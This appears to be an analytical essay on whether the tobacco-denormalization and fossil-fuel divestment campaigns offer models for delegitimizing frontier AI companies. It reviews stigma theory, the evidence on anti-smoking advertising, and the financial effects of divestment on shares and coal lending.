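# Tobacco and fossil-fuel delegitimization campaigns as models for frontier AI

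## What it means to delegitimize an industry

A delegitimization campaign is an organized effort to make the public, investors and governments stop treating a legal industry as an ordinary business. Health campaigners began one against tobacco around 1990, and climate activists began one against fossil fuels in 2011. Because both industries sold legal products at a large profit, the campaigns are natural precedents for considering whether frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the companies that train them) could lose its good standing in the same way.

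### Legitimacy and stigma

The sociologist Mark Suchman gave the usual definition of legitimacy in 1995: a "generalized perception or assumption" that what an organization does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of its society. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), which Suchman co-wrote, recommends dropping "desirable" because it blurs legitimacy with status and reputation. The paper sorts organizations into four states. Most are accepted, which means that nobody has questioned them lately. Some are proper, which means that somebody has evaluated and approved them, as a food inspector does with a factory. Others are debated, and a few are illegitimate, which means that people think they need radical reform or should cease to exist. To delegitimize an industry is to push it from accepted or proper towards illegitimate.

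Deephouse and colleagues expect the middle states to be unstable, since people tend to settle such questions one way or the other. But the tobacco case suggests that an industry can stay in the debated state for decades. *Discursive Struggles and Contested Stigma Extensions*, a study of American media coverage of the tobacco industry from 1980 to 2016, finds three phases of dispute. The first, over whether cigarettes did harm, ran until 1992. The study concludes that stigmatization is "neither linear nor complete".

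Stigma is a harsher judgment than a lack of legitimacy. Scholars usually credit the concept to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1963 described an attribute so discrediting that it turns a "whole and usual person" into a "tainted, discounted one". *A General Theory of Organizational Stigma* (Devers, Dewett and colleagues, 2009) applies the idea to companies. It defines an organizational stigma as a label that leads a group of stakeholders, such as customers or suppliers, to see a "fundamental, deep-seated flaw" in an organization, one that both discredits and "deindividuates" it. People see a deindividuated company as an example of a bad category and overlook its own record, so they view a cigarette maker with clean accounts and contented staff as they would any other cigarette maker.

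Devers and colleagues also describe how a stigma forms, starting when someone sees a company break a basic norm. The worse the act looks, and the more choice the company seems to have had, the more likely the observer is to decide that the company's values as a whole are hostile to his own. He then labels the company and retells its history in the worst light. The company is stigmatized only if a critical mass of the group adopts the label, which is more likely when the group already shares the accuser's values and the accuser has high status. People then deal with the company less, or on worse terms, partly because they fear being stigmatized themselves. In the 1990s, more than half of the charities that Philip Morris offered grants to turned them down. The theory consists of eight propositions based on earlier research and not tested on new data, but it gives a campaign a fairly specific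 list of conditions to meet.

A stigma may not spread beyond the group that holds it. In the early 2000s, labor activists called Wal-Mart evil while many customers and financial analysts admired it. *Organizational Stigma* (Hudson, Patterson and Dong, 2025) likewise places stigma "in the eye of the beholder". Revulsion in universities therefore may not reach a finance ministry or the people who buy the industry's products.

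Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with stigma.

A bad reputation is a judgment about one company's quality, for example that its cars break down or that it pays its suppliers late. Its competitors may well gain, and the company can recover by doing better work. Stigma makes people stop distinguishing between competitors. Devers and colleagues argue that it also always carries a strong negative feeling, such as disgust or fear, which a poor reputation need not.

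Strict regulation may work against stigma by making an industry more respectable. A regulator that inspects a company and passes it has vouched for it, and Deephouse and colleagues count state agencies among the main sources of legitimacy. The same effect would presumably follow from a licensing scheme for AI models as much as from food inspection.

A taboo forbids an act, no matter who performs it, whereas stigma attaches to an actor and may not extend to the act. Human reproductive cloning is close to taboo, and no respectable industry ever grew up around it, so there was none to discredit. As an example of stigma, Deephouse and colleagues describe gamblers who happily buy state lottery tickets but would never bet with a bookmaker, even at much better odds.

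### Core stigma and event stigma

*Against all odds* (Hudson, 2008) distinguishes between event stigma, from which an organization can recover, and core stigma, from which it cannot. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 was an event, and Exxon could respond by cleaning up, paying damages and changing how it ran its ships. Devers and colleagues note that companies in this position often remove the part of the organization at fault by dismissing managers or selling a division. A tobacco company, the standard example of core stigma, cannot recover this way because people object to the sale of cigarettes, which is its business.

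Oil companies have faced both kinds of blame. Each spill is an event, and the public can forgive it as an accident. Climate activists claimed that the ordinary product does damage even if no tanker ever leaks, and they were in effect trying to attach a core stigma to the industry. An AI company can likewise be blamed for an event, such as a leak of customers' data, or for its core business, if critics object to building ever more capable systems at all.

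A disreputable industry can stay in business for a very long time. Hudson calls core stigma "nonrecoverable", but this probably does not mean "fatal", since he starts from the premise that illegitimate organizations persist. In *Not with a Ten-Foot Pole*, he and Gerardo Okhuysen later found that men's bathhouses survived by shielding their customers, suppliers and regulators from the stigma.

### The user, the product or the industry

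An anti-tobacco campaign has to choose whether to discredit smokers, cigarettes or cigarette companies. Garfield Mahood, who ran the Non-Smokers' Rights Association, a Canadian campaign group, insisted on this choice in *Telling the Truth About the Tobacco Industry* (2002), a memorandum aimed at Canada's federal health department. Health departments had spent decades making smoking less acceptable and warning people about cigarettes. Mahood wanted to reserve the term "tobacco industry denormalization" for work aimed at the companies, because he thought it would mean nothing if it also covered smokers and cigarettes. He defined it as telling the public the truth about the industry's role as the "disease vector" of the tobacco epidemic, comparable to the mosquitoes that malaria control targets.

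The choice changes who carries the blame. The Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *Tobacco Industry Denormalization* (2004) advises campaigners to stop saying that smoking kills 47,000 Canadians a year and to say that tobacco industry products kill them. The association also complained that the companies themselves preferred to talk about the denormalization of smoking, since they could then pose as defenders of their insulted customers. (The 2004 text is a little looser than the memorandum: it lets the term cover the industry's behaviour "and its products".)

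Mahood's second argument bears more directly on AI. He wrote that ordinary regulation makes sense for a product that has a safe level of use, but cigarettes kill when people use them exactly as the manufacturer intends. He concluded that the government should aim to end the industry as it then existed by depriving it of customers, without a prohibition. His argument as stated does not cover products with a safe level of use.

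Mahood was an advocate, and his claims for how well the strategy works are an advocate's claims. The distinction holds up without them.

### The two campaigns

State health departments in the United States led the attack on the tobacco industry. California's ran advertisements in the early 1990s on the theme that the industry is not your friend, and Massachusetts and Florida also ran campaigns. The American Legacy Foundation followed with "truth", which Mahood called the largest anti-tobacco media campaign in the world. Its money came from the $206 billion settlement between 46 states and the cigarette companies. In Canada, Mahood's association and its allies got denormalization included as one of four goals in a national strategy in 1999, but the federal health department replaced it with "harm reduction" in 2001. The campaigners demanded higher tobacco taxes, smoke-free workplaces and the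 tightest limits on marketing that the law would allow. They also wanted respectable institutions to shun the companies, with hospitals keeping tobacco executives off their boards and universities refusing tobacco grants. The students' union of the University of Saskatchewan refused a tobacco grant of $250,000. The American Legacy Foundation credited messages of this kind with reducing youth smoking in Florida and California.

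The campaign against fossil fuels began with investors. *The Analogical Construction of Stigma as a Moral Dualism* (Ferns, Lambert and Günther, 2021) describes a movement of grassroots groups, under an umbrella organization called 350.org, that emerged in 2011 and was global by 2012. It asked universities, churches, governments and other public-minded institutions to divest on moral grounds, which meant selling their holdings in fossil-fuel companies and making no new investments in them. The paper presents divestment as a symbolic tool for stigmatizing companies that profit from climate change, and activists did not necessarily expect it to bankrupt them. By 2020, more than 1,000 institutions with combined assets of over $14 trillion had made some commitment to divest. People still argue about what divestment achieved, partly because that sum measures the size of the institutions rather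 than the value of the shares they sold.

### What frontier AI companies make

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make general-purpose models, which are very large neural networks that write text and computer code, analyse documents and images, and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer by themselves.

To train a model, a company runs enormous amounts of data through a network on many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, adjusting the network's internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well. Further training then shapes how it behaves. The result is a file. Nobody has bought anything yet, and the company cannot confidently predict everything the new model will be able to do.

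Selling access comes afterwards. The company runs the finished model on its servers and charges a subscription or a fee for each unit of text. Answering a customer's question does not in itself alter the weights or produce a more capable model. (Some developers publish the weights instead, and then anyone with enough hardware can run the model without them.)

An AI company could therefore stop training new models and keep selling access to its old ones. A cigarette company can't do the equivalent, because it must keep making cigarettes to sell them. The oil industry is closer to AI, because an oil company can stop exploring for new fields and still pump from its existing wells. But training models and selling access to them depend on each other financially. Customers, and investors hoping for larger sales, pay for the next training run, and a company that stopped training while its rivals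 continued would soon be selling an outdated product.

Critics of frontier AI can add a fourth target to Mahood's three. They can shame people who use chatbots, attack the existing models, attack the companies, or oppose only the training of more powerful systems. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, takes roughly the last approach. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities but does not ask anyone to withdraw the tools now on sale.

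### The argument from analogy

Comparisons between industries have themselves been campaign weapons. Ferns and colleagues found that the climate activists relied mostly on two, with apartheid South Africa and with tobacco, and that these let a fringe group borrow moral meanings that other people had already established. A comparison can do that job while being a poor forecast. As a forecast, the case for treating tobacco and fossil fuels as models for AI needs four premises:

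1. The campaigns against tobacco and fossil fuels weakened those industries.
2. They did so by mechanisms that one can identify, such as stigma that spreads to partners, lawsuits that expose internal documents, or the loss of a seat at the table where governments make policy.
3. Those mechanisms can work on frontier AI companies.
4. The usefulness, profits and strategic value of AI do not block them.

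If all four hold, a well-run campaign could weaken the frontier AI industry too.

The fourth premise is the most disputed. Doubters reply that smokers had little to lose but a habit, while people and governments expect a great deal from AI. Defenders can point to fossil fuels, where Ferns and colleagues stress that activists set out to stigmatize an industry whose products modern societies use every day and which could equally be celebrated for the economic development it made possible. But that example helps only if the first premise holds, and that premise is much more disputed for fossil fuels than for tobacco. "Weakened" in that premise can mean that an industry lost public respect, found capital harder to raise, or sold less, and a campaign may achieve one of these without the others.

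The second premise is less certain than it appears, because cigarette taxes, smoking bans, litigation and advertising against the industry all arrived in the same few decades and their effects are hard to separate. The Non-Smokers' Rights Association itself held that public education changes attitudes more than it changes smoking, and that laws account for most of the change in behaviour. On that view, stigma matters mainly because it makes laws easier to pass, and a campaign against AI companies would need legislators willing to pass them.

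How well the third premise applies to AI depends largely on whether a campaign targets the use of models or their training. Mahood's case rested on a product that kills in normal use, and most uses of a chatbot are nothing like that. A campaign against training would have to rest on harms that its supporters expect from models nobody has built yet. Tobacco and climate campaigners did not have to persuade people that products that did not yet exist would be harmful.

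## Tobacco industry denormalization and its results

California ran the first large campaign of the kind Mahood later defined, apparently without planning to. In 1988 the state's voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and reserved a fifth of the revenue for programmes to reduce smoking. The state health department hired an advertising agency. Paul Keye, one of its principals, later recalled that the agency's first work did not feature the cigarette companies, but his staff kept coming across them whatever topic they researched, and he said the companies "insulted our intelligence."

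### From invented executives to real ones

Earlier campaigns had mostly promoted nonsmoking. Minnesota, the first state to pay for statewide advertising against cigarettes, promoted it to children and teenagers in the late 1980s. The National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions* (2020) calls California's approach a "radical departure" because the state spent substantial money publicizing how the companies encouraged people to smoke and lobbied against interference by health authorities. The California campaign produced 113 advertisements in its first year.

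The campaign began in April 1990 with a newspaper advertisement written for readers who already knew that cigarettes kill people. It promised to go after the industry's marketing. A television spot showed tobacco executives in a smoke-filled room, working out how to win customers. The Christian Science Monitor's *California Offensive Will Spend Millions To Target Smoking* quoted the script: "This business needs 3,000 fresh volunteers each day." The industry protested that a government should not attack a legal trade.

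The executive in the 1990 ad was fictitious (Los Angeles Times, 1990), but California later used footage of real ones. In April 1994, the heads of the cigarette companies told a congressional hearing that nicotine was not addictive. The state edited news footage of the hearing into an ad called "Nicotine Soundbites", which ended with the line "Do they think we're stupid?" R.J. Reynolds threatened to sue for defamation. The health department publicly defended the ad but quietly shelved it a few months later.

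Florida took up the anti-industry theme in April 1998 with a campaign called "truth". Teenagers helped design it, and it showed young people confronting the tobacco companies. The American Legacy Foundation expanded it nationwide in February 2000. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database that rates social programmes, the foundation marketed "truth" as a youth brand, like Nike or Sprite, to the 12- to 17-year-olds most likely to smoke. The advertisements did not tell them not to smoke. Some used the industry's own past statements about its marketing. In the best-known one, young people pile 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent one day's deaths from tobacco.

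### From anger to not smoking

These advertisements rest on the theory that a teenager who learns that a company hid what it knew, or aimed its marketing at people his age, will conclude that cigarette companies lie and come to dislike them. He should then pay less attention to their advertising and be less likely to start smoking. Anger matters because few fifteen-year-olds are moved by warnings about lung disease at sixty, but they can immediately resent being manipulated by adults and rebel by refusing cigarettes.

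Hersey and colleagues tested the first steps with a telephone survey of 6,352 people aged 12 to 24, taken around the end of 1999. Freedman, Nelson and Feldman (2011), in *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*, give the results for the young adults in the sample. Those in states with an aggressive anti-industry campaign had 1.6 times the odds of agreeing that cigarette companies lie as those in states without one. The odds ratio was also 1.6 for the belief that the companies target teenagers to replace smokers who die, and 2.0 for the belief that they deny cigarettes are addictive. These are moderate differences. If half the people in a state without a campaign thought that the companies lie, an odds ratio of 1.6 would imply about 62 percent in a state with one.

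In the same survey, people with negative beliefs about the companies tended to dislike them, and people who disliked them tended to be at an earlier stage between never smoking and smoking regularly. Other researchers fitted statistical models to survey data from the campaigns and found the same pattern. But a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the attitudes or the smoking came first, and young smokers have a motive to think well of the companies that make their cigarettes.

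Philip Morris's youth campaign "Think. Don't Smoke", which ran during the same years, offers a limited comparison. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) followed young people over time and found that those who remembered "truth" became more hostile to smoking and were less likely to intend to smoke or to start. Those who remembered the Philip Morris advertisements were more likely to say that they would smoke soon. The comparison shows that telling teenagers not to smoke is not enough, although a stronger test would compare "truth" with a campaign that the industry did not sponsor.

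### How many people did not start

The most quoted result comes from *The Influence of the National truth® Campaign on Smoking Initiation* (Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues, 2009). The researchers used annual interviews from 1997 to 2004 with a national sample of 8,904 people who were 12 to 17 years old in 1997. They could not randomly assign teenagers to see "truth", so they used the fact that the amount of advertising differed between the country's 210 television markets and rose over time. They measured it in gross rating points, the percentage of the audience reached multiplied by the number of times it was reached. An extra 10,000 points, or about 100 viewings per teenager, was associated with a 20 percent lower risk of starting to smoke. From this they estimated that the campaign had kept about 450,000 young people from trying smoking by 2004.

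CrimeSolutions presents the figure as "fewer smokers", which is a stronger claim than the data support. The interviewers asked when people had smoked their first cigarette, and many people who try one never take up smoking.

In an earlier study, *Evidence of a Dose—Response Relationship Between “truth” Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking*, Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005) measured current smoking instead. They used an annual survey of roughly 50,000 school students and the same measure of exposure. The share who had smoked in the past month fell from 25.3 percent in 1999 to 18.0 percent in 2002. The researchers estimated that without "truth" it would have fallen to 19.6 percent. On that estimate, the campaign produced about 22 percent of the decline, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers.

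In a 2012 review, Malone, Grundy and Bero examined 60 articles on anti-industry campaigns and beliefs, covering nine smoking-related outcomes from smoking rates to intentions to quit. They judged the evidence "robust" that industry denormalization reduces smoking among young people, stops some of them from starting and makes smokers more inclined to quit. Results were mixed for other outcomes, such as young people's intentions to smoke. About two-thirds of the studies were surveys that did not follow the same people over time, and all the studies relied on self-reported smoking. The American Legacy Foundation had also paid for at least twelve evaluations of its own campaign.

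In three randomized trials, researchers showed school students different kinds of advertisement, and the ones that exposed industry manipulation did not reduce intentions to smoke. The reviewers answered that a few viewings in a classroom are a weak substitute for years of television, and that in one trial only 34 percent of participants correctly identified the anti-industry advertisements. This is a fair reply, but it means the case for these advertisements rests on comparisons between places and periods that also differed in other ways.

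The effect also seems to fade without continued campaigning. Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010), in *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media*, surveyed Florida teenagers after the state ended its campaign. Smoking was still falling in 2004, but by 2006 it had risen significantly among those aged 16 and over. Colston, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, followed 7,502 students who had never smoked by the end of high school. They found no link between the advertising in the students' area at 18 and whether the students were smoking one or two years later. Colston and colleagues suspect that the campaigns had a short-term effect that faded, but concede that television ratings have become a poor measure of what young people see.

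"Truth" probably kept a substantial number of teenagers from trying cigarettes while it ran. It is less clear how much of this effect came from attacking the industry, because the advertisements also dealt with addiction, disease and the ingredients of cigarettes. The US Food and Drug Administration later ran a campaign, "The Real Cost", that focused on damage to health and loss of control. Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, linked that campaign to lower odds of starting to smoke as well.

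### Taxes, bans and advertising limits

Proposition 99 raised the price of cigarettes through a tax and also paid for anti-smoking advertisements. The Los Angeles Times (1994) noted that a rapid decline in California's cigarette sales coincided with the first advertisements in April 1990, but the tax had risen only fifteen months earlier. The 2012 review left California out because the published evaluations had assessed the anti-industry messages together with the rest of the state's programme.

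In 1992, Governor Pete Wilson suspended the media campaign while the tax and the local programmes continued. Tobacco consumption then fell more slowly until a lawsuit by the American Lung Association restored the advertisements. This suggests that the advertisements had some effect of their own, although the suspension lasted only a few months.

Both of the "truth" evaluations adjusted for cigarette prices and each state's spending on tobacco control, because other policies clearly affect smoking too. Freedman and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which young adults were more likely to start smoking where prices had fallen further, and an American study in which 10 percent of students in smoke-free housing smoked, compared with 16.9 percent in housing that allowed smoking. Adjusting for a change that reached the whole country at once is harder, as with the marketing limits that the companies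 accepted in their 1998 settlement with the states. Comparing television markets helps, but exposure to "truth" rose in the same years, so the estimates may still include some of the limits' effect.

Even with perfect data, the effects of stigma and law would be hard to separate because each reinforces the other. The philosopher Kristin Voigt (2013) points out in *‘If you smoke, you stink.’* that smoking bans make smoking less visible and mark it as antisocial, while hostility to smoking makes it easier to pass bans and taxes. Adjusting for smoking bans may therefore remove part of stigma's effect from an estimate, but not adjusting may attribute effects of the law to stigma.

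Advertising bans and antismoking messages can also work against each other. From 1967, a federal broadcasting rule required stations to air free antismoking messages, roughly one for every three cigarette commercials. According to National Cancer Institute figures, the messages lowered consumption by 531 cigarettes per person a year, while the commercials raised it by only 95. Congress then banned cigarette commercials starting in January 1971. The free messages disappeared with them, and consumption rose again.

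A confidential Tobacco Institute memorandum, Malmgren's *CALIFORNIA'S ANTI-TOBACCO ADVERTISING CAMPAIGN*, sets out a plan to eliminate California's media money by working on the governor, the legislature and outside groups. Defenders of denormalization call this kind of reaction the "scream test", arguing that a company would not fight so hard against something harmless. The reaction shows that the companies feared the advertisements, but not how much damage the advertisements did, and the industry also fought Minnesota's gentler campaign.

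### Blame that lands on smokers

Critics object that these campaigns stigmatize smokers, who are disproportionately poor. Voigt takes her title from a British health service advertisement that contains no information about disease and shows a man at a bar losing interest in a woman once he gets close enough to smell her. Smokers in one study said that smoking bans made them feel like lepers. Ashamed smokers may hide the habit and avoid asking for help quitting, and some employers, including the World Health Organization, refuse to hire smokers. In a Norwegian survey of 7,792 people, 59.1 percent agreed that "most people think less of a person who smokes" (Sæbø and Lund, 2024, *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?*).

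Whether poor smokers feel this stigma most is less certain. Voigt cites one study that found they perceived more stigma and others that found they perceived less, perhaps because smoking remains ordinary among their friends and neighbours. That could spare them some shame but also make them less likely to quit, and they can still lose a job for smoking.

Attacking the companies is supposed to avoid all this. California's health department claimed that its advertisements recast smokers as the industry's victims, and Voigt thinks such messages can turn a smoker's guilt into anger at someone else. She finds this version of denormalization much easier to defend. Her argument is sound for anti-industry messages by themselves, but governments have rarely used them on their own. California's programme also set out to make tobacco less acceptable, and a smoker who has to go outside to smoke is unlikely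 to distinguish between the two policies. A campaign against AI companies could have a similar side effect on people who use chatbots, many of whom may use them because an employer told them to.

### Philip Morris considers leaving tobacco

Philip Morris's internal documents, which lawsuits later made public, show that its executives took the denormalization campaign very seriously. In the company's own polls around 1990, the public rated it below Exxon, even after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Image consultants compared its position to Volkswagen's after the Second World War.

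In 1990 the vice chairman of Philip Morris, R. W. Murray, wrote that tobacco could be a dying industry and that the future of the company, which had bought Kraft two years earlier, lay mainly in food. He proposed trying to improve the business climate for two years and, if that failed, getting rid of tobacco. In April 1994 management formally proposed to the board that the company split its food business from its cigarettes. All the senior managers supported the plan. The chief executive, Michael Miles, cited the negative media coverage, the barrage of lawsuits and a boycott of the company's food products by the campaign group INFACT.

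The financial argument was that cigarettes lowered the value of Philip Morris's other businesses. Investors paid more for a dollar of food earnings than for a dollar of tobacco earnings, but they valued all of Philip Morris as a tobacco company, so any food business it bought lost value on the day of purchase. This resembles the contamination that theories of stigma predict. But the analysts the company consulted attributed a discount of about 40 percent to fear of litigation, which gives even investors with no moral objection to cigarettes a reason to pay less for the shares.

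Executives also worried about morale. Murray called it his one significant concern about the future of the tobacco business, at a time when the business was very profitable. Frontier AI companies may be more vulnerable to low morale, since they depend on a fairly small number of researchers who can easily find work elsewhere.

The board dropped the plan within a month, on its lawyers' advice. Miles left soon afterwards, and two long-serving tobacco executives, one of them Murray, took over. The company chose to repair its image instead. It publicized its charitable giving, started a youth smoking prevention programme and in 2001 announced that it would rename itself Altria. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* reports that the companies never evaluated whether their youth advertisements reduced smoking, but tracked media coverage and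 the effect on their image.

The episode is the best evidence that stigma can influence a corporate board's deliberations, but its importance is easy to overstate. The 1994 plan would have moved the cigarette business into a separate company, which would have kept making cigarettes. Had Philip Morris sold the business outright, a rival such as R.J. Reynolds would gladly have bought Marlboro. Health campaigners would probably have gained politically, because a company that sold only cigarettes would have had fewer respectable allies when it lobbied against the campaigners.

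### Profits after three decades of stigma

Altria eventually spun off Kraft in 2007 and its foreign cigarette business, Philip Morris International, in 2008, but kept its American cigarette business. In 2024 Altria shipped about 10 percent fewer cigarettes than the year before, but its operating profit from cigarettes and cigars was still roughly 60 percent of revenue after excise taxes. Its net earnings were about $11 billion, including a one-off gain. Philip Morris International, many of whose customers are in poorer countries, made an operating profit of more than $13 billion that year on revenue of about $38 billion, although nearly two-fifths of that revenue now came from products such as heated tobacco and nicotine pouches.

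Tobacco companies can make large profits while their sales shrink because most of their remaining customers are addicted. When a company raises its prices, it loses some customers but earns more from the rest. Limits on advertising may even help established brands, since new brands have few other ways to become known.

The number of smokers did fall, however. *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* reports that 23 percent of Americans aged 12 to 17 smoked when "truth" began and 9 percent did in 2013. That decline is what matters to health campaigners, because each person who never starts smoking will probably live longer, whatever happens to Altria's shareholders. Opponents of frontier AI who want companies to stop training more powerful models need a different result, because training runs depend on revenue and investment. Cigarette companies kept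 plenty of both after decades as one of the most disliked industries in America.

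## How fossil-fuel divestment acts on capital and on politics

When a university sells its shares in Exxon, Exxon loses no money. The company received the cash when it issued the shares, and a later sale only passes them from one investor to another. Divestment could hurt an oil company only by lowering its share price, making loans scarcer, or changing what politicians are willing to do to the industry.

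Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013) examined these possibilities early in the campaign in *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*, an Oxford University study partly funded by the environmental group WWF-UK. They expected the political effects to be much larger than the financial ones. Later research has largely confirmed their doubts about the financial effects, except for coal.

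### Fewer buyers or lower profits

Divestment can hurt a company directly by making it harder to raise money. When universities and pension funds refuse to buy its shares, there are fewer buyers and the price falls, so the company raises less from any new shares it issues. If banks also refuse to lend to it, it pays more to borrow. Ansar and colleagues thought the effect through shares would be weak, because investors with no moral objection would see that the company's profits had not changed and buy the shares at the lower price.

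The indirect route lowers the profits investors expect. Divestment by respected institutions makes the industry look disreputable, so legislators find it easier to tax or restrict. Investors who care only about money then sell because they expect fossil-fuel companies to earn less. Ansar and colleagues argued that a campaign could push such investors out of fossil-fuel shares just by making a carbon tax look more likely.

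A hypothetical company shows how the two routes compare. It earns 100 a year forever, and investors want a return of 8 percent a year (the discount rate), so they value it at 100 ÷ 0.08 = 1,250. If divestment leaves fewer willing investors and those who remain demand 8.5 percent, the value falls to about 1,176, a loss of 6 percent. If the discount rate instead stays at 8 percent but investors see a one-in-five chance of a law that would immediately halve earnings, expected earnings fall to 90 and the value falls to 1,125, a loss of 10 percent.

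The second result depends on when the law could take effect. If the earliest date were ten years away, the loss would be less than 5 percent, because the company would keep its full earnings until then.

Ansar and colleagues use a different example, which makes the indirect route look stronger than it usually is. They take a guaranteed payment of $1,100 due in one year, worth $1,000 today at a discount rate of 10 percent, and cut its probability to 70 percent. This lowers its value to $700, and they note that the discount rate would have to rise to 57 percent to have the same effect. The rise has to be that large because the payment is only a year away. For the invented company, which earns forever, a rise from 8 to about 11.4 percent would cut the value by 30 percent.

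### Three waves of divestment

Ansar and colleagues describe divestment campaigns as moving in three waves, with examples from tobacco and apartheid South Africa. Religious groups and organizations whose mission conflicts with the industry sell first. In the 1980s, the American Cancer Society and the World Health Organization got rid of their tobacco holdings. The sums are small but attract attention. Universities and cities follow in the second wave. Harvard sold nearly $58 million of tobacco investments in 1990. In the third wave, the campaign spreads abroad and reaches large pension funds, and fund managers start to offer portfolios that exclude the industry.

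In 2013 the fossil-fuel campaign was just entering the second wave, and six colleges and 17 cities had committed to divesting. It has since reached the third. By 2023 the campaign's own database listed about 1,600 institutions with combined assets of around $40 trillion, including ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund.

Most university endowments and public funds hold fairly little fossil-fuel stock. Ansar and colleagues estimated that those in the likely target countries managed about $12 trillion, with only 2 to 5 percent of it in fossil-fuel shares. If all of them had divested completely, they would have sold $240 billion to $600 billion of shares, compared with the roughly $4 trillion value of the 200 largest listed oil and gas companies. The tobacco campaign suggested that most funds would never sell. After three decades, only about 80 of more than 1,000 funds and organizations had substantially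 divested from tobacco, selling about $5 billion of shares in an industry worth $500 billion.

The evidence that divestment leads to new laws is weaker than Ansar and colleagues suggest. They claim that "almost every" campaign they reviewed succeeded in lobbying for restrictive legislation, and name adult services as an example. But their table of nine campaigns lists no indirect effect for four of them: biotechnology, gambling, nuclear power and adult services.

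The order of events is also a problem for their theory. Their first example of a tobacco law dates from 1969, about a decade before the health organizations began to divest. They also explain that American pension funds sold tobacco shares in the mid-1990s partly because the Food and Drug Administration was moving to regulate cigarettes. South Africa fits better, since Congress restricted exports and loans to the country in 1986, after years of pressure from churches and students.

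### Small effects on shares

Several researchers have looked for the direct effect with event studies, which compare a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected from the wider market's movements. A team at the University of Waterloo, writing in The Conversation, reported that the shares of 200 fossil-fuel companies fell on the days of more than 20 divestment announcements. *Market reaction to fossil fuel divestment announcements* also found a negative effect, using 116 announcements between 2014 and 2019 and 51 US-listed companies. These studies show that investors noticed the announcements, but they do not show that prices stayed down. Ansar and colleagues had predicted that prices would fall temporarily, then recover once neutral investors bought the shares.

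The finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, asked how much divestment raises a company's cost of capital, the return it must offer its investors. They observed that large portfolios of "clean" and "dirty" shares rise and fall together, so an investor can swap one for the other at little risk and needs only a tiny extra return to hold the dirty shares that others refuse. A version of the paper on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025) puts the effect of current divestment at 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. That would reduce the invented company's value from 1,250 to about 1,249.

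That estimate assumes that socially conscious investors hold less than 2 percent of American stock market wealth. A trade group for such investors gives a much higher figure. Berk thinks that figure is too high, but he told Stanford Graduate School of Business in *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* that even it implies an effect on the cost of capital of only 8 basis points. The invented company would then lose about 1 percent of its value. According to Knowledge at Wharton, socially conscious investors would need to hold more than 80 percent of all investable wealth to raise the cost of capital by more than one percentage point. A one-point rise would reduce the invented company's value by 11 percent, about as much as the one-in-five chance of a bad law.

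Berk and van Binsbergen also checked their model against companies that joined or left a leading US index of socially responsible stocks, and found no detectable change in the companies' cost of capital. This supports their model, although an index committee's decision carries much less stigma than a public campaign.

However, Ansar and colleagues cite an older study by Hong and Kacperczyk of 193 tobacco, alcohol and gambling stocks from 1926 to 2006. Pension plans held less of these stocks than of comparable stocks, and these stocks had higher expected returns, which means the companies paid more for capital. But Hong and Kacperczyk attributed the higher returns partly to a greater risk of lawsuits, so part of the effect came through the indirect route. Higher returns also reward investors who ignore the campaign. Another study that Ansar and colleagues cite found that a portfolio of such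 stocks returned 19 percent a year from 1970 to 2007.

The best evidence for an indirect effect on fossil-fuel shares comes from Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo (2023). *Voice Through Divestment* found that when divestment pledges went viral, share prices fell at all companies with high carbon emissions, including those that no one had divested from, so sales alone cannot explain the fall. Investors may have concluded that the whole industry faced a harsher future, as Ansar and colleagues predicted. However, climate policy and energy markets were also changing as the pledges spread, so it is hard to be sure how much of the fall the pledges caused.

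### Large effects on coal loans

Lenders are harder to replace than shareholders. A bank that has lent to a mining company for years knows its business, and a new bank would have to learn it. Lending is also concentrated. Ansar and colleagues noted that five banks arranged 40 percent of the world's syndicated loans, which are large loans that several banks share. For this reason, they advised campaigners to focus on debt. South Africa offers a precedent. In 1985 Chase Manhattan quietly told its customers there that it would not renew their loans, and most other American banks still lending there soon followed. The country's debt crisis may have had causes other than the banks' withdrawal, since many developing countries had one in that decade.

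In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) scored the coal policies of 82 banks by the share of possible coal financing that each policy prohibits. Barclays, which bans new projects and gradually stops lending to companies that earn much of their revenue from coal, scores 0.93. The Japanese bank MUFG, which excluded only new coal power plants and mountaintop-removal mines, scores 0.14.

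Green and Vallee then measured how exposed each of 486 coal companies was to these policies, based on which banks had financed it between 2009 and 2013, before the policies existed. A company that happened to have borrowed from Barclays was more exposed than one that had borrowed from MUFG. By comparing companies of similar size and companies in the same country, they could largely rule out falling demand for coal as the explanation for the difference.

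A company with one standard deviation more exposure issued 20 percent less debt a year. It did not make up the difference by finding new banks or issuing shares. After 2015, its coal power plants were 41 percent more likely to close in any given year than plants whose owners had no exposure. The finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian producer, said in 2020 that the company's banks supported it well. By 2023, he said that coal producers found it "increasingly difficult" to attract outside funding.

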